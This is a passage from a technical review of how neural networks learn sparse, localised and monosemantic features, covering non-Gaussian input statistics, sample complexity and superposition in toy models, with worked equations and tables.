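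The sparse scheme also appeared in a ReLU network trained on 100 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. Three units each responded to one digit, on new images as well as on the training set. On photographs, van Meegen and Sompolinsky report results for sigmoidal networks. With 100 training images from three classes of CIFAR-10, the code was clear on the training images but disappeared on new ones. For ReLU networks the theory covers a single hidden layer, and simulations with two layers gave similar results. The added noise turned out to be unnecessary, but strengthening weight decay on the output weights as the training set grows seems crucial. The researchers believe this is uncommon in practice, so standard networks may not show these codes so clearly.

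"Sparse" here means that the code uses few units, but those units can be active often. The unit that responds to the largest class is active on half of all inputs. If it responds equally strongly to every input in that half, its kurtosis over all inputs is 1, the lowest possible value.

### When sparse features generalise worse

Using few units can reduce accuracy. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, compared rich and lazy training of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on random target functions on a sphere. The targets vary equally in all directions, and a parameter sets their smoothness. After rich training, the solution is a sum of no more ReLU units than there are training examples, and each unit adds a sharp crease. A smooth function needs a continuous spread of units, which lazy training approximates better.

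The difference shows in how fast the test error falls with the number of examples $n$. The error behaves as $n^{-\beta}$, and for very smooth targets in $d$ dimensions the exponents are

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}} = \frac{2(d-1)+2}{d-1}, \qquad \beta_{\text{rich}} = \frac{(d-1)+3}{d-1}.$$

For $d = 10$ the exponents are about 2.2 for lazy training and 1.3 for rich training, so ten times more data cuts the error by factors of about 170 and 22, respectively. For rough targets the two exponents are equal. The derivation uses asymptotic arguments rather than a full proof, and Petrini and colleagues checked it with simulations.

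They suggest that the same thing happens with images, because smoothly deforming an image hardly changes its class. Fully connected networks generalise worse on standard image sets after rich training, and their outputs vary more under such deformations. Rich training instead improves generalisation when the target depends on only a few directions in the input space, since units aligned with those directions can be insensitive to all others. Modern image architectures also benefit from learning features, so the disadvantage depends on the architecture as well as the target.

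### Few units in use need not be rare or meaningful

The L1 penalty depends on the lengths of the weight vectors, not on how often a unit is active. Parhi and Nowak's version does not penalize the thresholds, so a unit that fires on 1% of inputs receives the same penalty as one with the same weights that fires on 99%. Similarly, a sparse solution in a diagonal linear network uses few hidden units, but each of those is nonzero whenever its input variable is nonzero.

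A solution that uses few units need not have interpretable units either. Suppose the correct output is a ReLU applied to the sum of a thousand unrelated features, each symmetric about zero. One hidden unit can fit this target, but it is active on about half the inputs and responds to all thousand features, so it is *polysemantic*. Training has found the simplest description of the target in terms of ReLU units, which need not correspond to the causes of the data. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's basic test, the inputs were orthogonal and the labels random, so there were no causes to find, yet the ReLU network still produced a sparse code.

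## How non-Gaussian data produce filters like those of ICA

Weight decay, small starting weights and gradient noise affect how many units a network uses, but what those units detect also depends on the data. This is convenient to study in the first layer of an image classifier, where each unit takes a weighted sum of pixels, so its weights form a small picture called its *filter* or *receptive field*. ICA finds filters similar to those of image classifiers when it searches photographs for the least Gaussian directions, so classifier training may also move filters towards such directions.

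### The kurtosis of first-layer filters during training

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, tracked this as three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121) trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They saved each network's weights at 50 points and computed every first-layer filter's weighted sum, or *projection*, on randomly chosen image patches. They rescaled each filter's projections to variance 1 and averaged the excess kurtosis over filters. In all three networks, this average started near zero, rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and levelled off. In AlexNet, rough edge filters appeared during the rise and sharpened over the rest of training.

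These projections are taken before the ReLU, so thresholding didn't cause the rise in kurtosis. The filters came to respond weakly to most patches and strongly to a few. But this doesn't show that the network learned them *because* the directions were non-Gaussian, since edge filters have this property on photographs however they arise. The likely reason, given in *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025), is that a region of an image contains only a few prominent edges, so most responses are small and the large ones occur at edges. The kurtosis would also rise if a classifier learned edge filters simply because edges help to distinguish dogs from cars. To separate cause from consequence, an experiment has to remove only the non-Gaussian structure from the data.

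### Same covariance, different filters

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt ran such an experiment on artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image starts as Gaussian noise $z$ in which nearby pixels are correlated. An S-shaped function $\psi$, which levels off at −1 and 1, then changes each pixel to

$$x_i = \frac{\psi(g z_i)}{Z(g)},$$

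where $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. With a small gain $g$ the function is almost a straight line and the image stays close to Gaussian. With a large gain most pixels end up near one of two extreme values, and the image has sharp edges. The two classes differ only in their correlation length, the distance over which pixels tend to resemble one another, which is 2.8 pixels in one class and 5.6 in the other. The network had 100 hidden units, each with a weight for every pixel, so nothing in its architecture favoured small regions.

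The network learned to tell the classes apart with more than 98% accuracy. About half the hidden units detected long-range correlations and developed localised filters that together covered the image. The other half detected short-range correlations and developed wave patterns that extended across the whole image.

For the control, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images of each class with Gaussian ones of the same covariance. They matched the covariance of the finished images $x$, not the noise $z$, because the S-shaped function also changes the correlations between pixels. The network's accuracy on the control was only slightly lower, but every filter was an extended wave. The inverse participation ratio (IPR), which measures how concentrated the weights are, stayed near zero throughout training. The two data sets have the same means and covariances, so the localised filters learned from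 the original images must come from the non-Gaussian part of the data.

In a simplified model with a single neuron, the average weight update has two terms, one that depends on the covariance and one that depends on the *fourth-order cumulant*. This cumulant is the part of the fourth-order statistics that the covariance doesn't account for. It extends excess kurtosis from one variable to groups of four pixels, and it is zero for Gaussian data. With both terms, the filters became more localised as the gain increased. When Ingrosso and Goldt left out the cumulant term, the IPR was negligible at every gain.

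### Why one neuron's weights concentrate

The simplified model identifies the statistic responsible but not how it concentrates the weights. Lufkin and colleagues worked this out for a single ReLU neuron with no threshold, whose output should be 1 for the class with long correlations and 0 for the other. They assume that the data look the same after a shift in position or a change of sign, and that distant pixels are nearly independent. Early in training, and for a large number of pixels, the weights $w$ then approximately follow

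$$\frac{dw}{dt} \;\propto\; \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_1 w}}\right) - (\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1)\,w,$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the covariance matrices of the long- and short-correlation classes. The function $\varphi$, which Lufkin and colleagues call the *amplifier*, acts on each entry separately:

$$\varphi(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[X\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{X a}{\sqrt{2(1-a^2)}}\right)\right].$$

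Here $X$ is the value of one pixel in the long-correlation class, and erf is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

Multiplying $w$ by $\Sigma_1$ replaces each weight with a local average of the weights around it. The argument $a$ therefore measures how strong the weights are in the neighbourhood of a given pixel. The second term of the equation depends only on the covariances and mainly limits the overall size of the weights, so whether they concentrate depends on the shape of $\varphi$. For pixels with variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, expanding $\varphi$ for small $a$ gives

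$$\varphi(a) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(a - \frac{\kappa}{6}\,a^3\right).$$

Suppose two neighbourhoods have $a = 0.6$ and $a = 0.3$, a ratio of 2. For Gaussian pixels $\varphi$ is exactly a straight line, so the first term also pushes them at a ratio of 2 and their relative strength stays the same. If every pixel is +1 or −1, the excess kurtosis is −2 and the ratio of the pushes becomes $0.672/0.309 \approx 2.17$. The stronger neighbourhood's relative advantage then grows with each step until it dominates the filter. With an excess kurtosis of 3, as for Laplace pixels, the ratio of the pushes falls to about 1.72. The stronger neighbourhood's advantage then shrinks, and the weights settle into an extended wave.

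Lufkin and colleagues conclude that the neuron will localise if the pixels' excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative and won't if it is sufficiently positive. Near zero, the sign alone doesn't determine the outcome, because $\varphi$ can lie below the straight line for small $a$ and above it for larger $a$. They tested the prediction on two families of artificial data with adjustable pixel kurtosis, using 30 random sets of starting weights. The IPR of the trained weights was close to its maximum of 1 when the excess kurtosis was negative and nearly zero when it was positive. The IPR barely varied with the starting weights, so the data determined whether the filter localised.

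The starting weights determine *where* the filter localises, and the equation predicts this too. Lufkin and colleagues tested the prediction on data from the Ising model, a physics model in which neighbouring values of +1 or −1 tend to agree. They solved the equation numerically from 28 random starting points and compared each solution with a neuron trained from the same point. The two filters peaked at the same pixel in 26 cases (93%) and far apart in the other two. This agreement is better than the derivation guarantees, because the derivation assumes that no single weight dominates the sum, which stops being true once the filter localises.

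Networks with ten hidden units and fixed output weights learned sharply localised filters from pixels with an excess kurtosis of −0.93, and slow waves from pixels with an excess kurtosis of 3.28. The pattern was less clean when the output weights were also trained. In a random sample of four filters from one such network, trained on pixels with an excess kurtosis of −1.17, three were localised and the fourth was a wave.

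To generate *elliptical* data, one draws a random direction, stretches it to obtain the desired covariance, and multiplies the whole vector by a single random length. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the two covariances, a single ReLU neuron trained on such data can converge only to sinusoidal weights, rather than localised ones. This applies even to Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose projections all have infinite kurtosis. In a simulation with 40 pixels drawn from this distribution, a fitted sinusoid matched the trained weights with a relative error of about 10%. Because the random length multiplies all pixels at once, every projection is equally non-Gaussian and no direction stands out, as in the earlier example of a shared factor.

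### Pixel kurtosis and projection kurtosis

The two papers measure the kurtosis of different things, which may be why these results seem to conflict with the measurements on ImageNet, where filters became localised as excess kurtosis *rose* above zero.

| Study | Excess kurtosis of | Value | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci and colleagues, ImageNet classifiers | Projections onto filters | Rises above zero during training | Edge-like |
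| Ingrosso and Goldt, artificial images | Projections onto filters | Falls below zero during training | Localised |
| Lufkin and colleagues, trained neurons | Single pixels | Negative | Localised |
| Lufkin and colleagues, trained neurons | Single pixels | Positive | Extended waves |
| Lufkin and colleagues, ICA | Single pixels | 7.66 | Localised |

The kurtosis of a projection changes with the filter, even though the kurtosis of each pixel is fixed by the data. If the pixels were independent and all had excess kurtosis $\kappa$, the projection onto a filter $w$ would have excess kurtosis $\kappa \cdot \mathrm{IPR}(w)$, by the formula for mixtures of independent sources. A filter spread over many pixels has an IPR near zero, so its projection is nearly Gaussian. As the filter concentrates on fewer pixels, the excess kurtosis of its projection moves towards $\kappa$, whether $\kappa$ is positive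 or negative. In Ingrosso and Goldt's data, most pixels are close to one of two values, which makes $\kappa$ negative, so the kurtosis of the projections falls as the filters localise.

Pixels in photographs are far from independent, and an edge filter takes the difference between neighbouring regions instead of picking out one pixel. That difference is small in smooth areas and large at edges, so its excess kurtosis is positive. Training moves the filters towards less Gaussian projections in both kinds of data, but the excess kurtosis of those projections has opposite signs.

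The same formula explains why ICA doesn't depend on the sign of $\kappa$. ICA maximises the departure from a Gaussian in either direction, and for independent pixels the size of $\kappa \cdot \mathrm{IPR}(w)$ is greatest when a single pixel has all the weight. On pixels with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, ICA found localised filters, although the theory predicts that the trained neuron wouldn't. ICA and a neuron trained to separate two classes can therefore find quite different filters in the same data.

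The single-neuron theory also only partly explains the edge filters of image classifiers. The filters in the theory are localised but have no preferred orientation, and the labels depend only on correlation length. Ricci and colleagues describe it as an open challenge to construct artificial data from which a network can learn filters that are both localised and oriented.

Lufkin and colleagues' neuron is also an example of sparse weights without sparse activity. It is active on half of all inputs because it has no threshold and the data are symmetric about zero.

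### The number of samples needed to find one direction

An algorithm may need an enormous number of examples to find a non-Gaussian direction in data. Ricci and colleagues calculated how many are needed when the data have $d$ dimensions and are Gaussian in every direction except one, $v$. Along $v$, each input has a random value of +1 or −1 plus noise. They rescaled the data to have the same variance in every direction, a step called *whitening*, so that PCA and other methods based on variance can't detect $v$.

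Let $\alpha = w \cdot v$ be the overlap between the algorithm's current direction $w$ and the target direction $v$, both of length 1. In high dimensions two random directions are almost perpendicular, so $\alpha$ starts at around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.1 for $d = 100$. The average loss depends on $w$ only through $\alpha$. Because the data are symmetric and whitened, the terms in $\alpha$, $\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^3$ vanish, and the first term that depends on direction is proportional to $\alpha^4$. Theorists call the lowest power that appears, here 4, the *information exponent*. The slope of the loss is proportional to $\alpha^3$, which is only about 0.001 at the start, so the loss is almost flat there and random variation in the sample easily hides the slope.

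The most widely used ICA algorithm, FastICA, averages over a large batch of examples at each step. The squared signal in its first step is about $(\alpha^3)^2 = d^{-3}$. The sampling noise comes from all $d$ directions and has a squared length of about $d/n$ for $n$ examples, so the signal matches the noise only when $n$ reaches about $d^4$, while SGD with one example per step needs about $d^3$ examples.

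| Method | Examples needed | For $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, which takes exponential time | $d$ | 100 |
| SGD on a suitably smoothed loss | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| Ordinary SGD | $d^3$ | 1 million |
| FastICA | $d^4$ | 100 million |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The value $d^2$ is also the known limit for polynomial-time algorithms. Ricci and colleagues reach it by smoothing the loss, averaging it over directions far from $w$ to pick up signal from outside the flat region. This works only if the measure of non-Gaussianity that the algorithm optimises has the same information exponent as the loss. Excess kurtosis does in this example, but the two standard FastICA measures don't, so smoothing doesn't improve on $d^3$ with them. The right measure generally depends on the data, so practitioners can't choose it in advance.

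FastICA needs far fewer examples on photographs than the theory predicts. On ImageNet patches, it made no progress with $2d$ examples, but with $2d^2$ it found a non-Gaussian direction from the start. Ricci and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that images have third-order structure, such as skewness, which should be easier to detect than fourth-order structure. But FastICA's measures are symmetric and insensitive to odd orders, and the algorithm found nothing in artificial data with a third-order signal and no fourth-order one. The second was that projections of images have longer tails than the ±1 variable used in the theory. Replacing that variable with a Laplace one left the $d^4$ scaling unchanged but increased the random variation between runs, which may sometimes help.

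Their remaining explanation is that the signal in images is very strong. They measured the ratio of the fourth moment of projections onto learned edge filters to that of projections onto random directions. This ratio is 2 in the artificial data with a Laplace variable and tends towards a larger value in images. A stronger signal doesn't change the exponent, but it can compensate for it at the dimensions of an image patch. The evidence is tentative because the estimated ratio converges slowly as the patches get larger.

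### Networks learn low-order statistics first

The flat landscape may explain why kurtosis stays near zero for the first thousand steps on ImageNet. Near random starting weights, differences in means and covariances produce a much larger gradient than fourth-order statistics do. The cubic term in the amplifier function $\varphi$ is also small at first. With 400 nearly uncorrelated pixels and random weights, a typical $a$ is about 0.05, so even for ±1 pixels this term changes $\varphi$ by less than 0.1%. The neuron therefore starts by learning almost exactly as it would from Gaussian data.

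Researchers call this order of learning the *distributional simplicity bias*. According to *Position* (2026), Refinetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks trained with SGD first use differences between class means, then covariances, and only later higher-order cumulants. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes the same sequence in a single-layer classifier, where the decision boundary first depends on the class means, then rotates towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which also takes covariance into account, and finally adjusts to non-Gaussian structure.

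The usual test of whether a network has learned more than the mean and covariance is to train it on the original data and measure its loss on a Gaussian copy that matches both. If the losses on the original and the copy are equal, the network has not yet used anything beyond the covariance. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (Üre, Demir and Doğan, 2026) applies this test to data made by passing Gaussian noise through a polynomial, whose coefficients are chosen to set higher-order statistics such as skewness and kurtosis. A two-layer network with 512 hidden units was trained to distinguish these data from pure Gaussian noise. It relied on the mean and covariance first and used the higher-order differences later. The same happened with T-shirt images from a generator trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

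The experiment separates the Gaussian part of the data from the rest more cleanly than it separates the higher-order statistics from one another, because a single coefficient affects several cumulants. The second-order coefficient, for instance, changes both skewness and kurtosis. The only comparison is with a Gaussian copy, so the results also can't show whether the network learns third-order statistics before fourth-order ones.

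Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by learning to remove noise from them, learn in the same order as classifiers. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a model on greyscale images from CIFAR-10. For about the first 1,000 steps, it removed noise equally well from real images and from Gaussian copies with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on the real ones. A second experiment, on photographs of faces, gave the same sequence.

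Bardone and colleagues then analysed a simplified model in which the data have two special directions. One has a higher variance than the rest, and the other has ordinary variance but is non-Gaussian. The number of examples needed to find the first direction grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and the number needed to find the second grows at least as fast as $d^3$. But if the strengths of the two components are correlated across inputs, the second also needs only about $d$ examples. Bardone and colleagues compare the first direction to a broad, smooth wave in natural images and the second to a localised edge filter. The low-order statistics, which a network learns first, may thus help it find the higher-order ones.

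In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) found a related effect using a different decomposition. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an *amplitude* (its strength) and a *phase* (its position). If the statistics of the images don't depend on position, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, while the phases carry the edges and other higher-order structure. When the researchers combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, the result looked like a noisy bird.

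A two-layer network was trained to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested on patches with the phases swapped between the classes. Early in training, swapping the phases made little difference, so the network was relying on amplitudes. Later, its performance on the swapped patches got worse, which means it had begun to use phases.

If only the phases differ between classes and the $N$-dimensional inputs are white, SGD needs roughly $N^3$ examples. But natural images aren't white. The strength of their waves falls off as a power of frequency, and with such a spectrum the number of examples can drop to nearly proportional to $N$, even if the spectrum is the same in both classes. Simulations on textures and with deep convolutional networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 confirmed the speed-up. This may partly explain why classifiers learn edge filters so quickly. It can't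 explain FastICA's unexpected speed on photographs, though, because FastICA whitens the images first, which removes the power-law spectrum.

The simplicity bias may come partly from the data. *Position* suggests that networks may favour whichever patterns occur unusually often in the training data, and that in natural data these are patterns that low-order statistics can describe. If so, networks could learn higher-order patterns first from a data set in which those were the most common.

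## When separate factors get separate neurons: experiments in small models

Nobody has a complete list of the factors in a photograph, so it is hard to tell whether an image classifier gives each factor its own neuron. Researchers therefore study the question in small networks trained on artificial data whose factors they choose. In these models, whether each factor gets its own neuron depends on how often the factors occur together, how many neurons there are and what the training objective penalises.

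### Storing many features in a narrow layer

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a list of $n$ features into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild the list. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

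The column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not. The loss is $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, averaged over inputs, where $I_i$ is the importance assigned to feature $i$.

In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature was active on 20% of inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, such a network never stores more features than it has dimensions, however rarely the features are active.

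Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, they used a score equal to

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions) and 2/5 for a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is at least partly peculiar to their model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later study with equally important features, distinguishes partial superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out, from full superposition, in which it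 represents them all.

### The loss for two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features, one hidden dimension and no biases. With weights $W = [1, 0]$, the network rebuilds the first feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the second. The second feature is active with probability $p$, and its value is then uniform between 0 and 1, with an average square of 1/3, so the loss is $p/3$.

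With weights $W = [1, -1]$, the network stores the features with opposite signs, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, the output for the larger feature is too low by the value of the smaller, and the output for the smaller is zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. The smaller of two uniform values has an average square of 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the loss is $p^2/3$.

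At $p = 0.05$, sharing the dimension gives one twentieth of the loss from dropping a feature. Without the ReLU, the output for the second feature would be $-x_1$ instead of 0 whenever only the first feature is active, and sharing would give a loss of $2p/3$, twice the loss from dropping a feature.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly and found a further solution in which both weights are about $1/\sqrt{2}$. The network then outputs the average of the two features as its estimate of each. The loss for this solution is $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is the lowest of the three when $p$ is above 4/7.

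| Probability $p$ that a feature is active | Drop one feature | Opposite signs | Output the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0167 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.098 |

Unequal importance can make it better to drop a feature. If the second feature has importance $I$ below 1, the loss is $Ip/3$ from dropping it and $(1+I)p^2/6$ from sharing, so sharing is better only if $p$ is below $2I/(1+I)$. A feature with a tenth of the other's importance is worth storing this way only if $p$ is below about 0.18. As $p$ falls below that value, the better choice for the second weight jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues also found such jumps in trained networks and compare them to phase changes in physics. McGrath's solution shows that some of the other transitions are smooth. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the experiments, reported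 that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions.

### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

The hidden layer in these experiments is linear, so its individual units have no special role, as in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's linear networks. To study single neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well. They trained networks with ten features and five neurons, and examined the best of 1,000 runs at each level of sparsity.

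When each feature was active on at least half the inputs, each of the five neurons represented one feature, and the network ignored the five least important features. When features were active on 20–50% of inputs, three neurons still represented one feature each, while the other two represented three features between them. At 5–8%, every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

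This model gains nothing from the hidden ReLU. If it has hidden biases, it learns large positive ones that keep the neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore tried a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of each feature. One feature takes two neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without sharing. They trained 40-neuron networks on 100 features. All neurons were monosemantic when features were active on 30% of inputs or more, a few were slightly polysemantic at 10%, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%.

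So sparse features in the data can make individual neurons *less* interpretable. Polysemantic neurons can still have high lifetime sparsity. A neuron that responds to ten independent features, each active on 1% of inputs, is active on only about 10% of inputs. They can also look monosemantic. At intermediate levels of feature sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, so someone who looks only at the inputs that activate it most would miss the other features.

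An L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition from these models but raised their loss. Elhage and colleagues expect the increase to be large in language models, where many features are extremely rare.

### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

When there are enough neurons for all the factors, other conditions can make each neuron represent a single factor. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied two conditions from biology: neurons cannot have negative activity, and activity uses energy, defined as the average sum of squared activations.

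Suppose that two independent factors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, are uniform between −1 and 1. Two neurons could represent the factors separately, as $e_1 + 1$ and $e_2 + 1$, where the bias of 1 is just enough to prevent negative activity. The factors' variances contribute $2/3$ to the energy and the two biases contribute 2, for a total of 2.67. The neurons could instead mix the factors, as $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ and $0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2$. Because the factors are independent, each sum can fall as low as −1.4, so each neuron needs a bias of 1.4. The variances still contribute $2/3$, but the biases contribute $2 \times 1.4^2 = 3.92$, and the total rises to 4.59. If negative activity were allowed, neither code would need a bias and both would use the same energy.

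Whittington and colleagues proved this for linear codes in general, assuming that the factors are independent and have equal variances and equal, symmetric ranges. Among non-negative linear codes with a fixed total variance, those with the least energy have at most one factor per neuron. A second theorem extends the result to networks that receive only mixtures of the factors, provided that the mixing directions are perpendicular and equally long, and that the size of the output weights is fixed. Neither theorem limits the number of neurons per factor. For example, four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity, use the same energy as the original.

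The published version of the second theorem was wrong because it did not require the code to be linear. The corrected paper gives a counterexample with the same two uniform factors. It defines $u = (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (e_1-e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and uses four neurons with activities $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$. Subtracting the second activity from the first gives $u$, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives $v$, so a linear output can recover both factors, and no neuron needs a bias. Every neuron mixes both factors, yet the energy is $2/3$, half that of the best linear code with output weights of the same size. Splitting $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the same way also gives an energy of $2/3$, so coding one factor per neuron no longer uses less energy than mixing them.

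For nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of ReLU neurons to recover linear combinations of six factors from inputs that had been cubed. Early layers mixed the factors, and later layers separated them. In simpler linear networks, the neurons separated the factors only when training required non-negativity and penalized both activity and weights.

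An L1 penalty favours sparse activity, but it did not separate the factors in these experiments because of how the factors were distributed. With two uniform factors, the average size of the neurons' activity adds up to $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ if each factor has its own neuron, but only 0.94 if the neurons carry $u$ and $v$, so the penalty favours mixing. Uniform variables have negative excess kurtosis, and a mixture of them is closer to Gaussian, with a higher share of values near zero. For rare features, the penalty favours separation, because a single feature of strength 1 produces a total activity of 1 on one neuron and 1.41 when spread equally over two. Consistent with this, Whittington and colleagues found that the L1 penalty did separate categories when exactly one category was present at a time.

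### Why the joint range matters more than independence

Factors in real data are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition for any finite data set, again for linear codes with non-negative activity and penalties on squared activity and weights. Let $s_j$ be factor $j$ with its mean subtracted, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best code has one factor per neuron if, for every set of weights $w$ that mixes two or more factors,

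$$\left(\min\,[w \cdot s]\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k \langle s_j s_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \left(w_j \min s_j\right)^2.$$

The minima and the averages, written with angle brackets, are over the data set. The first term is the squared bias that a mixed neuron would need, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared biases of the separate neurons that could replace it. The middle term accounts for correlations. If the inequality fails for even one $w$, the best code contains mixed neurons.

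A mixed neuron needs a large bias only if its factors reach their extremes together. Whether the factors get separate neurons therefore depends on whether the data fill the corners of the factors' joint range. Measures of statistical dependence can predict this incorrectly, as two small data sets show.

| | Correlated pair | Plus shape |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of $(s_1, s_2)$ | All four combinations of +1 and −1, equal signs 95% of the time | $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$, equally often |
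| Correlation | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.71 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Energy with separate neurons | 4 | 2.8 |
| Energy with both axes rotated by 45° | 6 | 1.8 |
| Best code | Separate | Mixed |

The correlated factors are much more dependent, but all four combinations of their extreme values occur, including both at their lowest. The inequality holds for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. In the plus shape, one factor is always zero when the other is at an extreme. The sum $s_1 + s_2$ never falls below −1, so a mixed neuron needs only a small bias.

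Dorrell and colleagues tested the condition on many generated data sets and found that it predicted which ones led to separate neurons, while a measure of statistical dependence did not. In one case, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate neurons to mixed ones. A single point can matter this much because the theory requires a neuron's activity to be nonnegative on every input, so one extreme input can determine the neuron's bias.

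Their experiments with nonlinear networks showed the same pattern, but less sharply. In one, each image had a single lit pixel, and the network had to identify which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When region and position were independent and the network had non-negative activity and energy penalties, different hidden neurons encoded the two factors. Leaving out combinations at the corners of the range caused much more mixing of the factors within neurons than making them equally dependent while keeping the corners. Leaving out the combinations along the diagonal caused no mixing.

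Ordinary networks only partly meet these conditions. ReLUs keep activity non-negative and weight decay penalises large weights, but standard training lacks the penalty on activity that drives the separation in Dorrell and colleagues' theory.

### Polysemantic neurons despite ample room

Several features can share a neuron even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with at least as many dimensions as features, where each feature could have its own perpendicular direction, and some neurons still became polysemantic. Random starting weights can lead several features toward the same neuron, and a penalty that encourages sparsity, such as L1, or noise during training can keep them there. The survey describes this mechanism as established in simplified settings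 and also observed in trained models.

The two-feature example suggests why such an arrangement can last. An L1 penalty pushes each feature onto a single neuron but doesn't push two features onto different neurons. If two features have opposite signs on one neuron and are never active together, the network reconstructs both perfectly. Separating them then wouldn't lower the loss, even if another neuron is unused. This qualifies Elhage and colleagues' finding that an L1 penalty removes superposition, since a neuron can be polysemantic for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions.

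Chance collisions of this kind can be common. If each of 100 features were assigned independently and at random to one of 100 neurons, about 26 neurons would have two or more features. Even with 10,000 neurons, the chance that at least two features share a neuron would be about 39%. Real training is not this random, but the calculation shows that a modest number of spare neurons would not rule out sharing.

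*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) showed that changing which local minimum training finds can make small networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss. The more monosemantic minima had moderately negative biases, which can stop a neuron from responding to weak inputs. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 and 0.2 for two features between 0 and 1 responds to either feature alone when its bias is zero, but with a bias of −0.3 it doesn't respond to the second feature alone.

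Jermyn and colleagues also found that adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic but required more compute. It is less clear whether monosemantic neurons help or harm performance in larger models. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which more capable models were more monosemantic.

### Features that occur together

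The worked example assumed independent features, but features in real data often occur together, as fur and ears do. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that were always active together. When the networks had enough dimensions, they stored the members of a pair in perpendicular directions, and otherwise they placed them side by side. They stored features that were never active together in opposite directions, where sharing a dimension added no error.

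When dimensions were scarce and features were often active, the network stored only the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ of a correlated pair and lost their difference. With three pairs in two dimensions, all three pairs merged this way when the features were active on 25–50% of inputs, and none merged at 5% or below. A direction that responds to such a combination would look like a single feature to someone who didn't know how the data were made.

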